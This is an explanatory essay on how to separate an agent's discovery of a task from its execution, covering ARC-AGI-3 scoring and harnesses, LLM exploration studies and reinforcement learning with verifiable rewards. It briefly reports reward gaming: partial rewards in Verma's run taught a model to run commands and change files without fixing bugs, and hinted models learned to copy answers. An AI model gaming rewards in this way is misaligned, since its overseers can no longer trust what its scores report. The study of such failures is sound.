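In the last task, a sign behind a barrier showed which colour of object to collect, and the agent lost a point for collecting a wrong one. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The agents that learned both to identify the task and to carry it out from the final reward scored about zero, because they had learned to avoid all the objects rather than risk collecting a wrong one. Someone who saw only that score might think they could not walk to an object.

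### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often test language models, which can adapt to a new task by reading a record of their earlier attempts, with no change to their weights. This is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. Some of these studies measure task identification and task execution separately.

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, asked models to explore a grid of rooms containing balls with hidden values. After each episode, a program calculated the best return that anyone could achieve with the information the model had gathered. The distance from this figure to the maximum is the exploration gap, and the distance from the model's actual return to this figure is the exploitation gap. In the room with eight doors, this corresponds to replacing the agent's walking first. For the last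 episode, as shares of the maximum return, the averages were:

| Agent | Total shortfall | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Random walk | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini had almost the same total shortfall for opposite reasons. GPT-4o had discovered little more than a random walk would have, while o1-mini had found nearly everything of value. But the models were instructed to explore, so o1-mini may have given up rewards on purpose, and its large exploitation gap does not prove that it was bad at collecting balls it knew about. A final episode with instructions to collect as much as possible would test this. Grams and colleagues also tried replacing the program that calculated the best return with a language model, but its estimates were unreliable. A substitute executor has to be very good,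 or its mistakes will look like poor exploration.

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) fixed the exploration by giving models a ready-made history of a five-armed bandit problem, then asked for the arm with the highest average reward so far. GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially with long histories, which partly explains why earlier studies had found it poor at complete bandit problems. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. On harder problems, where the best arm depended on changing circumstances, every model did worse than a simple linear regression. In separate tests of exploration, the models were good at suggesting promising candidates from a very large set, such as possible titles for a research abstract.

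Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how models divided a budget of noisy laboratory tests between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three of five models spent most of the budget on repeats. When the researchers gave these models a list of untried candidates, they repeated fewer tests, and on real protein data two of them made much better final choices, so part of their trouble was thinking of new candidates. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) similarly reports both how often each player chose the option that looked best and the total reward lost.

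Other studies hold one part fixed. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026), the agent identifies a test task from a dataset it did not collect, so its return does not depend on its own exploration. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the part of an agent that identifies the task and transfers it to simulated robots with different bodies, each with its own movement controller. According to the paper, agents identify tasks less efficiently when they have to learn to move at the same time.

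Scores that combine task identification and execution are still common. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compares models by their reward as a share of the maximum, and simple scripted strategies beat them on every task. The score alone does not show why, but the paper also examines individual episodes. In one task, the model often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining budget nearby. *METTA* (2026) compares agents on robot-arm tasks by success rate, and success requires both identifying the task and carrying it out.

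Training methods for language agents also increasingly use the two loops. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains a model over several attempts at the same task and credits early attempts with the rewards of later ones. This encourages exploration, but the training objective again sums rewards over the trial, so readers need the return for each attempt to see whether the model explores first and succeeds later.

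*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) adapts DREAM to a model that asks for medical findings and then decides what to do. In one phase, the model is rewarded for gathering evidence that reveals the patient's hidden condition and is not allowed to make a decision. In the other, it is rewarded only for its decision and sees only the findings it asked for. The evaluation combines the phases into one dialogue, which is necessary because a model that does well in each phase separately can still ask too many questions or stop too soon when it has to choose between asking and deciding.

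## Scoring agents that must work out the goal themselves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that test how well AI systems learn something new (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In each game, the player must work out what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and completing a level is the only reward.

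According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and programs get the same information: which actions are available, that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. Nobody tells them the rules or what a win looks like. In a game called ls20, the player has to change a symbol until it matches another object, then carry it across a map to that object. A new player has to discover which shape it controls, what changes the symbol and why the symbol matters.

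ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which describes an early trial with three public games, divides a player's actions into *exploration*, which probes the game to find out its rules, and *execution*, which applies a strategy to reach the goal. This distinction is close to the one between task identification and task execution. However, the benchmark's score combines both kinds, counting every action a player takes on a level until the level is complete.

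### How the score works

For each level that a program completes, let a be the number of actions it took and h the human baseline, the number that a typical successful newcomer needed. The paper gives the level score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A program that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A program scores zero on any level it never completes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

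A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a program that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. Agent A explores for 40 actions and then reaches the goal in 10 more. Agent B knows the goal at once but takes 50 actions to reach it.

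| | Exploration | Execution | Total | Score | Score if told the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 4% | 100% |
| Agent B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Later levels can help tell the two agents apart. If all five levels of a game have a baseline of 10 and follow the same rules, agent A scores 4% on the first level and 100% on the others, for a game score of 93.6%, while agent B scores 4% on every level. But real levels also introduce new mechanics, so agent A may have to explore again, and a low score on level 4 could have either cause.

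To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a program once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. Agents A and B finish with their last permitted action. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the limit's effect on scores negligible because a slower win would earn less than 4% of the level's credit, but this overlooks the credit for later levels, which a program can reach only by completing the earlier ones. An agent that discovered the goal slowly, needing 60 actions on the first level, and then matched the baseline on the other four would score 93.5% without the limit. With the limit, it would score zero because its run would be censored before it finished the first level.

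### Two versions of the 1.15 cap

The paper gives two conflicting caps on level scores. Its formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring, so the highest possible level score is 1.15², or about 132%. In the text, level scores range from 0% to 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, part of the benchmark's online documentation, squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. This matches the paper's text and is probably the rule in use.

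The difference matters when an agent makes up for a slow level with fast ones. Suppose it earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, and the last level has a baseline of 50 actions. The formula lets it take up to 83 actions on the last level and still score 100% for the game, while the documentation's rule lets it take only 59. The agent therefore has 33 extra actions for exploration or clumsy play under the formula, but only 9 under the documentation's rule.

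### Whose performance the baseline represents

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game, and a game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts, so the third-lowest count is the baseline whether four or five people succeed.

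A level's baseline excludes people who never completed that level. On the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The claim that humans score 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

The unsuccessful players' discovery times are also hard to estimate. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1 minutes, so many people stopped before a typical successful player would have finished. They may have given up because they were stuck, or because they expected to solve another game, and earn its $5 bonus, sooner.

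The level each person reached better indicates where they had trouble. In the game lf52, four of 11 players completed all ten levels, four completed nine, and the other three completed at most one. Those three probably never worked out the basic idea. In bp35, only two of 14 players completed all nine levels, but at least ten completed six or more. Most players must have understood the basic idea, so their difficulty came later.

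The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize changed it after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, however well the person played afterwards. With a baseline set by one of the luckiest explorers, other people's bad luck would have counted as poor reasoning. The same update raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, and the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

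momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, criticises the rule for punishing any performance below the human level so heavily that it is almost a yes-or-no test. That is an exaggeration for a single level, since an agent that needs 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69%. It is a fairer criticism of how people may read the average. A benchmark score of 60% could come from moderately inefficient play everywhere, or from perfect play in 60% of the games and no progress in the rest.

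### Clicking 350 times before anything responds

StochasticGoose, the winner of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition, used a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so it could avoid wasting moves on the others. A recording of the game vc33 shows its long search. It began with nearly 350 clicks that had no effect, then learned which parts of the screen responded and started to use them.

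The agent had discovered what it could click on, but it still reached the goal largely by trying things until a level ended. Logging both the first effective click and the first completed level would separate discovering what is clickable from discovering the goal.

People need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33. Under the limit that ARC Prize later adopted, a program would have to stop after fewer than 25 actions, long before StochasticGoose got its first response. Even with no limit, a win after 350 clicks would score about 0.02%.

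StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58% and 18 completed levels. An entry that searched systematically completed 12 levels in about 278,000 actions and scored 3.64%. Another, which used a language model, completed only five levels in about 12,000 actions but scored 8.04% because it played efficiently on a few levels. Ranking by completed levels would have put the systematic search ahead of the language model.

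ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search. For the full benchmark, it required that a program pressing buttons at random for a million steps complete no level after the first. First levels can be easier because they serve as tutorials. On the first level of ls20, a random player wins one time in 355. These tests measure how likely a player is to reach the goal by luck, without anyone having to judge which actions count as exploration.

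### From 0.5% to 100% within a year

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model on its leaderboard, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the next OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same in both tests, but each used a different *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

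With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
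|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Later models show similar gaps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation announced on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model, presumably with the adapter, though it doesn't name the harness.

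Any comparison between models has to account for the harness. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With the same harness, the increase is from 7.78% to 62.7%.

In the foundation's separate competition, programs must run on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

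### What better memory explains

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra worked out the goals and reached them in nearly every game. ARC Prize also reports that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model had the same weights in both tests, so its lower Standard scores can't mean it was unable to work out the goals.

More thinking did not make up for the loss of memory. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still scored 96.7%, according to TNW, 34 points above the best Standard score. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points under the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, partly because there was so little left to gain.

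OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level of the game cd82. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. OpenAI changed both settings together, as ARC Prize does with the adapter, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

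These comparisons also don't show which part of the game suffers when memory is poor. A model that forgets its earlier moves might never collect enough evidence to identify the goal. It might identify the goal, fail to write it down and have to discover it again. Or it might remember the goal but lose track of its plan halfway through. All three add actions, so we can't tell from the total which one happened.

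An experimenter could test this by adding one fixed sentence to the Standard harness that states the current level's goal on every turn. If most of the gap between the harnesses disappeared, the main effect of poor memory was to keep the model from finding or retaining the goal. If the gap remained, the model was losing something else, such as the rules or its plan. Adding a second sentence that states the rules would help separate those two possibilities.

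Some agents already write down what they have learned. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition program that tests guesses about a game with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. The program scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. If every entry in such a file included the number of the current action, the file would show roughly when the program discovered the goal. The timing would be inexact because a program can confidently record a wrong guess, or act on a correct one before recording it.

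### Why ARC Prize counts everything together

ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and finding out what to aim for is part of acquiring a skill. The benchmark tests four abilities: exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a route. A test that supplied the goal would not measure goal-setting. The combined effort of finding the goal and learning to reach it is also the measure that matters to someone who wants to use a program in unfamiliar situations, because nobody will be there to state the goal.

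A single total also avoids having to label each action as exploration or execution. A player who moves towards a suspicious-looking square is testing a guess and, if the guess is right, approaching the goal, so the label would depend on what the player was thinking. If only execution counted, an agent could improve its score by exploring exhaustively before making any serious attempt.

The main weakness of a single total is that a low score doesn't show what went wrong. To score 100%, an agent must match first-time human players on every level, which it can hardly do without both finding the goals and reaching them efficiently. But a score near zero could have many causes. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. The model could evidently read the screen and carry out a solution, but its original score didn't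 show this. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out why the models failed, and sorted their mistakes into three patterns. Both models had scored below 1%. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a false belief about the goal that an action count would not show.

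The total also leaves out discoveries made before the test. A model that has trained on thousands of similar games may need little exploration because it has already learned what goals such games tend to have. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private and excludes specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect everything a company trained its model on. It had already found signs that Gemini 3 had learned the format of ARC Prize's earlier puzzles. The model used the correct colour for each number in those puzzles, although the prompt did not give the colours.

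A harness can raise the score by improving how a model works out the rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against the recorded moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. Part of the gain came from giving games that scored below 80 a second run at a higher reasoning setting and counting the better result. A first-attempt score would be a fairer measure of how fast the system learns.

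These objections are no reason to replace the total. They are reasons to run additional tests, whose results can stand beside it.

### Stating the goal, stating the rules or replaying a level

Telling a player the goal is the puzzle-game version of the supplied-task baseline in meta-reinforcement learning. Telling it the rules is a separate intervention, because a player can know that two symbols must match without knowing how to change them, or know how to change them without knowing that they must match. An experimenter can combine the two in four conditions:

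| | Rules not stated | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal not stated** | The ordinary test | The player has to infer the goal |
| **Goal stated** | The player has to infer the rules | Mostly planning and execution remain |

Each condition needs fresh players, or fresh copies of a program with no memory of the game. Suppose a program takes 50 actions in the ordinary test, 45 when it knows the rules, 20 when it knows the goal and 12 when it knows both. Finding the goal would then be its main difficulty, since knowing the goal saves 30 actions when the program doesn't know the rules and 33 when it does.

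The experimenter should compare action counts here rather than benchmark scores, because the human baseline includes exploration by people who had no instructions. A program that knows the goal could easily beat that baseline and reach the score cap, which would hide any further improvement. A comparison with people would require giving some of them the same instructions.

The wording needs care too, because "Make the two symbols match" also reveals that symbols can change. A program may fail to connect the word "symbol" to the right squares on the grid, which would then look like trouble with execution.

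The player can complete a level, keep its memory and play the same level again, which doesn't require anyone to put the goal into words. If agent A needed 50 actions the first time and 10 the second, about 40 of the original actions were for things it no longer had to do. Agent B would need about 50 both times, unless practice improved its play.

A player can do well when replaying a level without understanding it. ARC Prize has published software that scores 100% on all the public games by repeating recorded human solutions. A program could do the same with a recording of its own solution. A new layout with the same rules and goal would be a better test, because the player would have to plan a different route.

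For each level, the foundation estimates the fewest actions someone who already understands the game would need, and subtracts this from the fewest that any person used on a first attempt. It attributes the difference to exploration and learning the mechanics. But a first-time player may also take a clumsy route even when the goal is clear, so the difference includes some poor execution. Having the same people replay each level in a new layout would help separate poor execution from exploration and learning.

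### People with instructions or altered pictures

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on people learning Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and then has to enter it. Some participants first read the game's instructions, and others first watched an experienced player briefly. Both groups scored higher at the start than people who had done neither.

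Part of an ordinary beginner's learning curve in Frostbite is therefore spent finding out what to do. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the goal, because the instructions also explain the rules and watching a good player also teaches useful techniques. ARC Prize credits later work from the same laboratory with helping inspire how it plots people's progress against their number of actions.

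In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had people play a game without instructions. The game had ladders to climb, dangers to avoid and a princess to reach. The researchers also made versions that worked the same way but disguised what the objects were or made them hard to tell from the background. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and over 20 minutes to finish the most heavily disguised version.

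The shortest solution did not change, so players probably spent most of the additional time working out what things were and what to do with them. Some of it may have gone to execution, which is harder when a player can't easily see a ladder and has to remember where it is. When the researchers changed only the textures, people took about twice as long, while a reinforcement-learning program did about equally well on both versions. The program had no prior knowledge of ladders in either version, so changing the textures didn't put it at a disadvantage.

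In both studies, people's first attempts depended on what they already knew or could guess from the pictures. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to remove much of this advantage by ruling out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still rely on basic expectations about objects, shapes and movement. A human baseline from these games should therefore include more exploration than one from Montezuma's Revenge, where most people recognise a key and guess that it opens a door.

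## Training language models on tasks they almost never solve

A mathematics problem states its goal, so a language model, unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, doesn't have to work out what counts as winning. It may still make thousands of attempts without reward if it never reaches the right answer.

Developers often train models on such problems using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known one or, if the task is to write code, runs the code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Each attempt is an episode, and the model receives only one reward, at the end, even when its reasoning is long.

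### Why a group of failures gives no gradient

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (Programs add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

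If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no gradient.

For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The model therefore learns nothing from about 124 of every 125 groups. Groups of 64 would raise the chance of at least one success to 6.2%, but would require eight times as many attempts. If training returns to the problem ten times, with eight attempts each time, the chance that the model never solves it is still 92%.

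Each problem therefore has its own discovery time, which *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the "time to first positive". The paper sets this time to infinity if the model never solves the problem during the run, but treating the problem as censored would be more accurate.

A first success can also be a poor sign of progress. In one experiment with 1,024 training problems, about 120 went from no success in 64 attempts to at least one, while 116 went from at least one success to none. Many of these changes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average has a 46% chance of solving it in only one of two 64-attempt tests, even if the model doesn't change between them.

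### A stable run that did not learn

Training can also collapse, and fixing the collapse does not by itself make the model succeed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes six training runs that tried to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software projects. In the first, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens (words or pieces of words) within about 30 steps. The sixth, on about 280 tasks, remained stable for 146 steps, but the mean reward went from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test.

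The mean reward was well above zero because Verma had added partial rewards for actions like running commands and changing files. These rewards got rid of the all-zero groups, but they taught the model to perform these actions rather than to repair bugs. Someone who saw only the mean might think the model was fixing 18% of the bugs.

Verma concludes that the task was too hard for a model of this size to learn from such sparse rewards. But the small number of tasks or the misdirected partial rewards could also explain the result, and this run isn't enough to tell which did. The distribution of successes across tasks also matters. If every attempt had a 5% chance of passing a test, 34% of groups of eight attempts would contain a pass. If the model instead always passed on 14 of the 280 tasks and never on the others, no group would contain both a pass and a failure. A log of successes for each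 task would distinguish these cases.

### What pass@1 and pass@k measure

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Researchers average both over a set of problems. For one problem with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p equal to 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1,024 is 64%. If c of n recorded attempts were correct, the usual estimate is

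1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. It works only if k is no larger than n.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it always solves four of them and never solves the other six. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 40%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 99.9% to 40% because it can no longer solve six problems that it almost always solved within 64 attempts before training.

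### New solutions or more frequent ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models with one attempt per problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Almost all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

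A base model might get a right answer by guessing, so the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The researchers concluded that training made existing solutions more frequent and did not produce fundamentally new ones.

Average pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only the problems that the initial model failed to solve in 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. This comparison needs a control, because a problem with a success probability of 0.001 has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 without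 any training.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, ran such a control on 20 published models and their bases. Yang checked 121 cases in which the trained model had solved a physics problem and its base had given eight wrong answers. Given 56 more attempts at each problem, the bases solved 87. In 22 of the other 34 cases, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed when Yang generated new answers. Nine more differed only in the form of the answer, and three were real gains in physics. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, newly solved problems, minus those that only the base solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1.

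Much of the remaining gain came from finishing within the token limit. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, however good its reasoning. On problems where trained models had gained by finishing more often within about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that limit and their base models scored 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%. A short limit can therefore make a model appear unable to solve a problem when it only needs more tokens.

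Yang's results apply to base models that had already learned to reason at length. One of the physics problem sets also excluded problems that a related model never solved, which limited how many new solutions could appear.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. But the same result could occur if training only made the agent use a solution the base model already had more often. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, the chance of solving it at least once in two attempts after training is 64%, compared with 56% in 16 attempts before.

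*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence. Its trained model solved three problems from a 2025 mathematics contest that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved, and both of those models assigned very low probability to its correct solutions.

The clearest evidence for new solutions comes from a task where researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters using rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step.

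Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After training only on easier levels, it could solve problems at these two levels within 16 attempts. Most of its training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts, so it could earn rewards from the start.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also logged when the model discovered and reused each shortcut. Discoveries peaked at around 10,000 training iterations, and by the end most of the model's multi-step shortcuts were reused. Unlike a curve of final scores, this log separates discovery from mastery within the solutions.

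They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. At four levels that required shortcuts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The version they started training from had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yang examined 26 steps that made the difference between a trained model's correct answer and its base model's wrong one, and found all 26 in the base model's other attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also think the base model supplies the parts of a solution, and they found that useful shortcuts depended on pretraining with chains of simplifications. Training can combine familiar steps into a solution that the base model would almost never have completed, but it seldom did so in the published models that Yang tested.

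*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting pass@k results. Learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but the model also forgets how to solve some easier ones. Pass@k may rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little, and fall on heavily trained ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot.

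### Why repeated failure does not prove absence

If a model fails n times in a row, its success probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, that limit is 0.29%. A model that solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, on average, would fail all 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that n attempts per problem generally don't determine average pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems. They used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate what a researcher could infer from only 16. Across four cases, the highest failure rate at k = 1,000 that fitted the data ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

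Whether a model can produce a solution at all also depends on how it samples tokens. If every token keeps some probability, the model will eventually write any text that fits within its length limit, though Yue and colleagues acknowledge that finding a correct solution by sampling random tokens would take an astronomical number of attempts. They used a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which can make a rare solution impossible. A finite test can show that a solution is too rare to find in a given number of attempts, which is usually what matters for training.

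### Long flat stretches before sudden gains

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B to write programs in an unfamiliar language based on a game about sorting robots. The model had solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. It made no progress when training rewarded only programs that passed every test.

The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

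The model may have found many correct programs during the flat stretch, which Sun and colleagues call exploration. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 successes in 450 steps, and a rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350. The delay could therefore have come mostly from slow learning after the first success, as in Vastola and Rajan's model, rather than from exploration.

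Another of their experiments supports this reading. The task was to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and the model could already solve some of the problems before training. Even so, its success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

The earliest successes may also reinforce the wrong behavior. According to *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a model that can't yet reason through a long problem correctly earns most of its rewards from lucky guesses, which give it little useful information. Its accuracy rises quickly once correct reasoning is common enough to earn noticeable rewards.

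Partial credit didn't always work: on a harder family of robot problems, the model learned to pass more of the tests but never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier problems also had mixed results. Training on pattern matching prepared the model for the original robot problems, which also involved finding patterns, but training on numerical comparisons of similar difficulty did not.

### Hints and partial solutions

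An experimenter can also supply the start of a solution, as a reset in a game places the agent closer to the reward. *POPE* (2026) gives the model a short opening from a correct solution, chosen so that the base model can succeed at least once. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The model gradually learned to solve hard problems without the opening, including ones that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to teach it. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) also adjusts how much of the solution the model sees.

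A model's success rate with help can overstate what it can do alone. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), models given the answer during training often learned to copy it, which was useless in tests where the answer wasn't provided. Abstract hints worked better than direct ones, and they worked better when introduced only after ordinary training had levelled off.

Training with hints has often produced small gains on standard benchmarks. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, without hints, the model failed all four attempts on 25.6% of about 8,000 training problems. Adding partial solutions to training raised its average on one group of benchmarks from 79.41 to 80.13. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that adaptive hints improved its lowest-scoring measure by 91% in relative terms, but only from 0.7 to 1.4. The other 11 measures improved by 0.1% to 8.5%.

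Solving a practised problem without its hint is also easier than solving a new one. Yang trained a model with 8 billion parameters on hard physics problems and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in several ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score on new problems from 0.16 to 0.26. Putting hints in the prompt added 0.01, within the margin of error, and using a teacher's full solutions lowered the score by 0.05 compared with ordinary training. The experiments were short, with one run for each kind of help, and language-model runs can differ widely, so they could have missed a small benefit.

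Even without hints, the model improved mainly on the problems where it had earned rewards. When Yang trained it repeatedly on 60 hard problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on the other 293 hard training problems or on new ones.
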